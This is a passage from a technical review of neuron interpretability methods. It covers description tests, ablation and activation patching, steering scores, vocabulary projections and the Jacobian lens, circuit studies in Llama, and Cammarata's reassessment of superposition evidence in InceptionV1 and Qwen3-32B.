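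Kopf and colleagues first tried the method on output neurons, whose meaning is known. In four classifiers, the correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, while random ones scored 0.44 to 0.49. The generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the ranges overlapped heavily. They then compared three description methods on neurons just before the output layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses words with a model that compares images and text, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which searches for the label that gives the best AUC, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, though a test based on AUC favours it. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, partly because it produces descriptions that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" or "nothing". In ResNet18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers.

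This test can expose a description that is wrong or too broad, but not one that is too narrow. Unit 136 in ResNet-50 responds to snow and, less strongly, to dogs. Pictures of snowmobiles would activate it far more than most photographs do, so the description "snowmobiles" could score close to 1 even though it leaves out dogs. Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing labels test for this reason. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) likewise compares generation tests to precision and detection tests to recall. When both are used, as in the audit of GPT-2 XL, each can catch errors that the other misses.

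For text, *SAGE* (2025) has a language model write sentences from the description and counts those that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of its original top ten examples. This threshold excludes the very weak activations that the audit counted.

### Do selective neurons matter to the network?

Two descriptions can fit the same inputs but differ on what the network does with them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about systems in which one model describes an activation vector in words and another rebuilds the vector from those words. Conflicting explanations can lead to equally good reconstructions, and only an intervention can distinguish between the explanations.

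The simplest intervention is ablation, which Bau and colleagues used on the units for ski resorts. To ablate a direction v instead of a neuron, researchers remove the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

h_ablated = h − ⟨h, v⟩·v

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) sets a sparse autoencoder feature's entry to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest. Because rebuilding introduces errors, the paper compares the result with an unaltered reconstruction instead of with the original model.

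In 2018, two groups drew opposite lessons from ablating neurons in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons with a clear preference for one class matter more than others. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 4 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

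Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured the network's loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the increase in loss when it was removed. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This effect came mostly from the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that activate them most, may be misleading. They added that they had measured only selectivity for classes, and that the result might not hold for features such as textures or parts of objects.

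In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed individual units and measured the change in accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely change the overall figure, because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by 10 points or more.

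Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed. But they found that removing more selective units caused larger losses in the class most affected. The biggest of 365 class losses will often look large by chance, so they ran a control in which they rotated the layer randomly, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Removing these random directions did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing units.

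They also tested whether a unit's concepts predict what it does. They trained a classifier on the overlap between units and labelled concepts in three networks to predict which of 365 classes would be harmed most by removing a unit. It was correct for 39 per cent of the units in two other networks.

So the measurements in the two papers are compatible, but the warning against studying selective units doesn't follow from them, because a unit that barely affects average accuracy can still be essential for recognising bedrooms. A difference in training may also matter. Morcos and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which Zhou and colleagues found to reduce how much any class depends on single units.

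An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. Morcos and colleagues note that dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, can encourage a network to duplicate information across units. The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. In the same study's CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average activations harmed performance more than setting them to zero.

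### Swapping an activation between two inputs

Ablation shows that a neuron matters for something. Activation patching, which swaps in the neuron's activation from another input, can test whether the neuron carries a specific piece of information. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If swapping in the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" changes the answer to 2001, the neuron carries the year.

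They built such tasks for several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. The score was the share of 256 input pairs for which the swap produced the expected answer. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way, so they swapped groups. They ranked the neurons by how well OpenAI's descriptions of them matched the concept, then swapped the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent and so on.

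Editing neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as editing neurons chosen at random. Only those chosen by descriptions of numbers did better than random, and they still had far less effect than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that tracked the tokens best accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, so editing the right neurons could influence the tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the successful method used activations on the test inputs themselves, whereas OpenAI's descriptions came from general text and were often vague. For example, a neuron described as responding to numbers might detect them or compare two of them.

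### Steering with a fixed strength

To test a description by steering, Paulo and colleagues have the model continue the same prompts with and without the intervention, and give both texts to a scoring model. If z is the description, the score is

S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

where p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to the description after reading the text. The score is high if the steered text makes the description much easier to guess.

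Strong enough steering can make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe but uninformative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength, measured by the KL divergence from the model's ordinary predictions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also controls the strength, and has a judge use the description to pick which of three sets of texts was steered by the feature. The other two sets are steered by random features.

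In Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing and steering scores had a slight negative correlation. One feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. A poor result in a prediction test can mean that a feature is easier to describe by its effects than by the texts that activate it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, ranks tests of effects as the most rigorous. Such tests suit claims about effects, but an accurate description of when a neuron activates can still fail them.

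### What a passed test leaves open

The same result can be weaker evidence for a direction than for a neuron. A layer has only n neurons, but every direction has infinitely many close neighbours with almost the same scores, so a prediction test can't show that v is the right one among them. Ablating v also affects directions that overlap with it. If another concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to v, removing v takes away a quarter of that concept's own score. The damage from ablating a neuron may instead come from a meaning that the description omits.

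| Test | What a good result rules out | What remains possible for a neuron | What remains possible for a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, detection | The description is unrelated to the activations | It fails on inputs too rare to be in the sample | A neighbouring direction fits just as well |
| Generated inputs | The description is far too broad | The neuron has other meanings | The direction mixes several concepts |
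| Ablation | The network does equally well without it | The damage comes from another meaning | The damage comes from an overlapping direction |
| Swapping | The value has no influence on the answer | The neuron plays this part only in the chosen task | The swap activates a dormant pathway |
| Steering | Changing it has no effect on the text | Ordinary inputs never activate it so strongly | The model never uses the direction itself |

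Failed interventions also need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues argue that success on even one task is strong evidence for a description, whereas a failure might only mean that the researchers chose the wrong task. Each further failure makes the description less credible but never quite refutes it.

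## Should a neuron be described by what it adds to the network?

Most descriptions of neurons are about the inputs that activate them, and these descriptions often fail tests of what the neuron does. In a transformer, researchers can study an MLP neuron's contribution more directly by interpreting the output vector it adds to the residual stream. The neuron always adds the same vector, so they don't need to collect activating examples.

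### Turning an output vector into words

To predict the next token, a transformer rescales the final residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The same calculation works on a neuron's output vector:

scores = W_U · norm(w_out)

where norm is the final rescaling step. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the neuron makes more likely when its activation is positive, and those with the lowest scores are the ones it makes less likely. When the activation is negative, the two ends of the list change places.

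Leaving the rescaling aside, suppose that the dot product of w_out with the row for "John" is −0.5, and with the row for "the" it is 0.3. At an activation of −6, the neuron adds 3 to the score of "John" and subtracts 1.8 from the score of "the". The ratio between two tokens' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their scores, so the neuron multiplies the probability of "John" relative to "the" by e^4.8, or about 120. Someone who read only the top of this neuron's list would miss this effect, because the dot product for "John" is negative.

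*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to work that Geva and others began in 2021, which characterised MLP layers as memories that promote particular concepts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) treats the stream at each token as a distribution over the vocabulary that changes from layer to layer. Each MLP layer's update to the distribution is a sum of smaller updates, each from a single output vector. Many of these smaller updates promoted a concept people could recognise. Geva and colleagues used their findings to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50 per cent, which suggests the word lists do reflect what the vectors do.

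### Descriptions from inputs, outputs or both

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether such word lists lead to better descriptions than activating examples do. They took 80 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,560 in all, and had GPT-4o mini describe each one from different kinds of evidence. One was the usual top-activating texts. Another was the projection of the neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary. For a third, they fixed the neuron's activation at a high value while the model processed 32 random prompts, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. This method takes a little more computation than the projection, but it includes the effects of later layers on the neuron's output.

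The researchers then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, Llama continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified the neuron. They repeated this for each of two other randomly chosen neurons. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

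| Description based on | Passed the input test | Passed the output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Top-activating texts, best of many candidates (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Projection onto the vocabulary | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Tokens that changed most under amplification | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| First, third and fourth descriptions joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

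Descriptions based on activating texts barely beat guessing in the output test, with a pass rate of 36.9 per cent. If the judge recognised the right texts for some neurons and guessed for the rest, it recognised them for about 5 per cent of neurons. For descriptions based on the projection, the figure is about 19 per cent, which is still low. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which may make their neurons hard to steer with. The best descriptions of autoencoder features in the residual stream passed about 66 per cent of the time.

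The input test is easier, since even a useless description should pass about half the time. It also can't detect when a description is too narrow. Even so, 71.2 per cent is a good result for a method that uses no inputs, and it suggests that what activates a neuron is often related to what the neuron adds.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining both kinds of evidence works best on both tests. This is less clear for neurons than for the autoencoder features they also studied. In the table, Choi and colleagues' descriptions score highest on the input test, and the projection alone scores slightly higher than the combination on the output test, though that gap is within the margin of error. The combination comes fairly close to the best score on both tests, which none of the separate methods does.

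Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not distinguish between concepts that a neuron promotes and concepts that it suppresses. Some gated neurons have strong activations of only one sign. If that sign is negative, fixing the activation at a high positive value puts the neuron in a state that ordinary text never produces, so a correct description of the neuron's usual effect could fail the output test.

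For 100 autoencoder features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the researchers compared the input and output descriptions by hand. The two were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13. In 23 cases the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in the remaining 23 each gave a different part of the meaning. One feature activates on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Neither fact alone explains the feature, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

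Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some autoencoder features are "dead", meaning no text in the dataset activates them, so there are no examples to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress, and activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1 per cent of those in MLP layers. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so chance may account for some of the successes.

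### The Jacobian lens

Projecting a vector straight onto the vocabulary leaves out every layer between the neuron and the end of the model. This matters little for a neuron in the last few layers, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from the projection did worse in the output test for early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that includes the later layers' response.

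If we change the stream slightly at layer ℓ and token position t, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. For small changes the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. The matrix is different for every prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions:

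J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t), with t′ ≥ t

To read a neuron's output vector, we multiply it by this matrix before projecting it:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ · w_out)

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the direct projection. Because t′ can be later than t, the J-lens also accounts for words the model may produce several tokens ahead.

Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens for whole activation vectors and used it to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But at intermediate layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

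A small example shows what the average can and can't reveal. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and the unembedding matrix takes the score of "snow" from the first, the score of "rain" from the second and nothing from the third. A neuron in layer 3 has the output vector (0, 0, 1), so both words score zero in the direct projection. But in half of all contexts, layer 7 adds twice the third coordinate to the first, so the neuron's vector reaches the end of the model as (2, 0, 1). The table shows the neuron's J-lens scores, without the rescaling, for three versions of what layer 7 does in the other half of contexts.

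| Layer 7's response in the other contexts | "snow" | "rain" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| It subtracts twice the value from the first coordinate | 0 | 0 |
| It adds twice the value to the second coordinate | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, the lens shows an effect that the direct projection misses. In the second, the lens shows no effect, although the neuron strongly affects "snow" in every context. In the last, the neuron seems to promote "snow" and "rain" together, although it only promotes one at a time.

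The real lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so a given vector gets the same reading in every context.

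The readings also give an incomplete account of what a model represents, because most of its features lie outside the set of vectors that the lens can express as a few words. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, likewise distinguishes this set from the model's actual "cognitive space", which researchers hope the set approximates.

### One addition for unrelated inputs

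In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to answer three common objections to studying neurons: a neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

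The "John" neuron works like a logical "or", activating for either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic by its inputs but not by its output. Training a model to predict the next token can favor such a neuron, since the same output vector is useful for both facts. If the neuron also helped with questions about a president or a singer called John, its activating texts would seem even less related, but its effect would be just as simple.

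A neuron could also be polysemantic in its output. The vector it adds might be the sum of a direction for "John" and a direction for something unrelated, such as "snow". Whenever it promoted one, it would also promote the other, and other neurons would have to correct the mistake. Superposition could produce neurons like this, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

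This is the strongest evidence so far for describing neurons by their outputs, but some of the unity is guaranteed because every neuron has exactly one output vector, however varied its inputs are. A neuron therefore can't add one direction for hackers and a different one for evangelists. The experiment can show that this vector usually contributes one recognisable concept. But recognising a concept takes judgement, and people easily see themes in a list. The BERT annotators found patterns even in the top sentences for random directions.

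The 1 per cent figure covers only neurons that contribute more than one meaning at once, so it isn't an estimate of how many neurons have more than one meaning. A gated neuron can add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others, and the vector and its negative may promote unrelated things. Later layers may also respond to the same vector differently in different contexts, as in the last row of the table. In either case, a neuron can have two meanings without ever contributing both together.

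### Do outputs keep their meaning from layer to layer?

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and they describe neurons as writing in an approximately fixed basis. If the same vector meant "snow" in layer 10 and "tax" in layer 20, researchers would need a new dictionary for every layer.

Some stability follows from a transformer's design. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so moving an output one layer later only removes it from the input of the layer in between. The result is more informative when the output is moved much farther, because many more layers could have responded differently.

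The three-coordinate example shows how this finding could hold even though representations change between layers, which is partly why Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens. The vector (0, 0, 1) has the same effect whether we add it in layer 3, 4, 5 or 6, because layer 7 turns it into "snow" in every case. Its meaning is fixed across these layers, but the direct projection shows nothing in any of them. The vector loses its effect only after layer 7. Neurons in much of a network could therefore share a set of directions that differs from the one the unembedding matrix reads.

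### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap agree with earlier researchers that facts are distributed across neurons. You usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a distributed fact can still be readable, and the model seems to recall it through several interpretable paths.

We would expect this if many neurons add to the same answer. Suppose "John" leads the next-best name by 3 points. Ten neurons each add half a point to the score for "John", and the rest of the network puts the other name ahead by 2. Switching off any one of the ten cuts the lead to 2.5 and leaves the answer unchanged, and researchers would have to switch off seven to change it. Each neuron therefore looks unimportant when removed alone, even though its output is clear and relevant.

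However, being "related" to a fact is a loose criterion. For the question about the fourth Gospel, neurons that promote "John", "saint", "Greek" or "author" would all qualify, and so might a neuron that promotes first names in general. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the neurons are related to the fact than active neurons chosen at random would be. Even if every neuron is readable, a researcher still has to change many of them to correct or remove a fact.

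### Detecting text and steering with neurons

In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap tested how useful neurons are in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons from open models based on the neurons' top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. This required no training or labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons' output vectors as steering vectors changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

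Detection depends on when a neuron activates, so a neuron that responds to both hacking tools and the Gospels would raise false alarms. Steering uses only the output vector, so the mixture of inputs doesn't matter. But the two results don't establish that neurons are clearer in their outputs than in their inputs, because they compare neurons with different alternatives, and a classifier trained on labelled examples is a particularly strong one. Hewitt's vectors, which steered a model towards four different behaviours at four lengths, also show that a vector can steer well without representing a single concept. The steering result is therefore better evidence that the neurons are useful than that their descriptions are complete.

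### What an output reading leaves out

Some neurons may have effects that no list of words can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect their output methods to work poorly on features that are hard to put into words, such as those that track a token's position in the text. A neuron could also influence which earlier tokens an attention layer attends to, so its effect on the next word would depend entirely on those tokens. The J-lens averages over such effects, so it may show nothing.

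A neuron can also change the output through the final rescaling. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the final stream is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Rescaled to length one, it gives "snow" a score of 0.6 and "rain" 0.8. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 12), the length becomes 13, and the scores fall to 0.23 and 0.31. "Rain" still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.08, so the prediction is less certain. The direct projection and the J-lens would each give this neuron a score of zero for both words.

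Other neurons may cancel each other out. Suppose one neuron adds (1, 0, 0) whenever another adds (−1, 0, 0). If we described them separately, we would say that one promotes "snow" and the other suppresses it, although together they have no effect on the prediction. Ablation could seem to confirm these descriptions, because switching off either neuron alone would change the score of "snow" as expected. Researchers have to look at the neurons that are active together to discover the cancellation. Tigges and colleagues therefore trace how earlier neurons cause a neuron to activate and how its output affects later ones, which also allows its role to vary with the context.

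A strong connection in the weights may never matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that link interpretable parts of a network but are irrelevant or even harmful to its behaviour, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Such connections can arise because many features share a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which suggests a role that neither plays on real text. Anthropic had earlier seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens.

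Word lists could mislead in the same way. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. An output vector that points towards one word will usually point partly towards others. A neuron that is active only in computer code might have "snow" high on its list, but if "snow" is never a plausible next word in code, that part of the neuron's output has no practical effect. The simplest way to find out whether a listed word matters is to look at examples of when the neuron activates.

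### Is "John" one concept?

Describing a neuron by the tokens it promotes can make it look more unified than it is. If a neuron promoted "bank" both in texts about rivers and in texts about money, its output reading would be a single word for two different concepts. Similarly, the token "John" can refer to a piece of software or an evangelist. This kind of description can also make a neuron look less unified than it is, because one concept may have several names, each with its own token.

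The shared word is probably a fair description of this neuron, which is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the last layers, abstract concepts give way to representations tied more directly to the next output. At that stage the model is mainly predicting the next word, and "John" is the right word in both cases.

A neuron in layer 5 that did the same would be harder to judge, because later computation may depend on which John is meant. The neuron still need not be polysemantic. If concepts combine by addition, the model could represent the evangelist as a vector for the name plus vectors for the Bible and authorship, and the password cracker as the same name vector plus vectors for software and security. The neuron would then supply the name vector. One could test this by copying the neuron's activation from a Gospel prompt into a password prompt and checking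 whether the model still treats John as a program.

Even then, "adds 'John'" would be enough only for someone who wants to know how the neuron changes the prediction when it is active. Predicting whether it will activate on a new prompt requires knowing which Johns it responds to, and the output vector can't be used to tell, because it is the same for all of them.

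## Are neurons good units for interpreting today's language models?

Describing both what activates each neuron and what it adds is a lot of work in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. It is worth doing only if neurons are good units, meaning that a manageable number of them account for any given behaviour and each has a short, accurate description. In 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in current language models meet both conditions, and others soon objected.

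### Circuits for choosing a verb

A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers usually find circuits by scoring each unit, keeping the highest-scoring ones and checking whether the model behaves the same way without the others. If networks spread each concept over many neurons, a working circuit should need far more neurons than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B.

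Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. They used four sentence patterns, some with a second noun as a distraction. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it. Their measure, m, was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

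To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full is the value for the whole model and m_none is the value with every unit at its average. Suppose the whole model prefers the right verb by 5 points, and by 1 point with every unit at its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 points, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, in which only the circuit's own units go to their averages. With a perfect circuit, this would bring m all the way down to m_none.

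A unit's attribution score estimates how much it contributes to m:

score = (a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂m/∂a

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on one sentence and a(x′) is its activation on the other sentence of the pair. The score is high if the activation differs between "parent" and "parents" and m is sensitive to the activation. The derivative can change as the activation moves from one value to the other, so the standard method, integrated gradients, averages it over points in between, ten in this case.

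The newer method, RelP, takes a single derivative in a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the rescaling of the stream, the attention weights and the curve of the gate at their values for the given sentence, so everything in it is linear except the gated neurons, which still multiply two readings of the stream. If the stream doubles, both readings double and their product quadruples, so the derivative credits the neuron's inputs with twice its activation. RelP halves the derivative at each such product, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to compute the scores, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

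With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which earlier comparisons had used as "neurons". They were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP this gap closed, and about 200 hidden units, counting a neuron separately at each token, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Neurons also came close to autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Neurons have the practical advantage that their circuits contain no reconstruction error. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a circuit of its features may need to include the leftover error, which nobody can interpret.

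A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, since each of the 200 neurons could have several other meanings that never come up in these sentences. The sentences are also very similar, so the averages preserve whatever the model does in the same way for all of them. The circuit has to supply only what distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues looked at readability in a second task, with 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Earlier research using learned features had found separate components for these steps in a different model.

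For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From these, they hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions, taken from Choi and colleagues, were particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the components from the earlier research. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

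They also scaled a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. Its negative pole is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". On most questions, scaling this neuron alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is strong evidence that the neuron plays the same role across questions. In the audit of GPT-2 XL, by contrast, no single neuron controlled any of the tasks.

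The six groups are weaker evidence that neurons in general are readable. The researchers knew which groups to look for and picked 23 of the 257 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 also had high attribution scores. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest grouping neurons automatically.

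### A new reading of the classic examples

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata proposed the more general working hypothesis that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread the evidence. The essay begins with the InceptionV1 examples that had persuaded much of the field, including Cammarata, that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

One is a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a neuron that detects cars seemed to pass its signal to a set of neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition. They thought the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons would read back out. But that would require a later neuron that responds to the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. This was the only such circuit in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

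According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, AI agents traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and found that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, whether dogs or cars. Synthetic images had shown dogs because the training data contains so many that the optimisation drifts towards dogs and stays there.

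The two readings differ in what later layers have to do. In the superposition reading, a later neuron would need to combine several dog neurons so that the dog content cancels and only "car" remains. In the new reading, each neuron passes on something true of the car, that we see it from the front, so nothing needs to cancel.

The other example is the cat-and-car unit. 高 reports that it detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, give it its most negative values. The researchers found this by adjusting the synthesis to follow the paths in the network that real photographs use, which addresses the problem Geirhos and colleagues had found with synthetic images.

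The new description is better than "cats and cars" if it correctly predicts what else activates the unit, and foxes and fireboats suggest that it does. It fits less obviously with the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also found. This layer uses ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so later layers receive the same value for a ball as for anything else below the threshold. Round shapes help us work out what the unit's weights measure, but the network can't use the unit to detect round shapes.

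### Recursive generalization

Many neurons respond to things that share no single shape or theme. Cammarata attributes most of this to recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning spreads during training from one thing to a related thing, and from there to another. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 illustrates this for images with a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that spreads to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and finally to broccoli.

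Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Cammarata's explanation has a weakness, because with enough steps we could connect almost any two things. To test it, we have to watch the neuron during training. If the explanation is right, each new response should be linked to one the neuron already has, whereas a network that groups concepts arbitrarily should add responses without such links. Cammarata reports seeing linked responses everywhere so far, including in the least legible neurons of a retrained InceptionV1.

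A researcher who knows one meaning of a neuron can search nearby for the others if the neuron's concepts spread step by step, but not if they are grouped arbitrarily. Even when the search works, the final description may still need several parts.

### What happens when a network runs out of neurons?

Superposition is supposed to occur when a network has more concepts than neurons, so one can test for it by removing neurons. According to 高, Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, but their meanings were broader than those of the original neurons. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

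This is a fairly undemanding test of superposition, though it looks like a direct contradiction. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, only rare concepts shared neurons. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so even someone who believes in superposition should expect little of it here.

Results from InceptionV1's last layer are more informative, because that layer represents rarer things, such as particular kinds of car. Almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret in the original network. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons were easy to interpret. This held across a 300-fold range of model sizes, though a single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller networks, while the larger ones had different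 neurons for different kinds.

The result is harder to reconcile with the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied. It had only 512 neurons, so if small networks form broader concepts, its neurons should have been broad but clear. Instead, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14. This may be partly because the rater scored weak activations as well as strong ones. The model also had a single layer of ungated neurons, and its architecture could be part of the cause, since Cammarata attributes the confusion in InceptionV1 to that network's architecture. Cammarata also found that autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, whereas Bricken and colleagues found the opposite for features such as the one for Arabic.

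### Ninety per cent of poles

For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B:

| Share of neuron poles | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

By contrast, the 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves.

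Cammarata says that the share depends on how many of the weaker activations one counts. One neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, while weaker ones are about other voyages and about steam engines, so including the weaker ones may raise the number of roles one finds from one to three. The tools can also make a neuron appear to have more roles than it does. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

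Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. If each pole independently has a 90 per cent chance of having one main meaning, both poles do in only 81 per cent of neurons. Even among those, a neuron whose positive pole means "snow" and whose negative pole means "tax" would count as polysemantic in an older survey, while Cammarata would count two successes. There is a good case for counting poles, but the result isn't comparable with earlier percentages.

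### Keeping only the strongest activations

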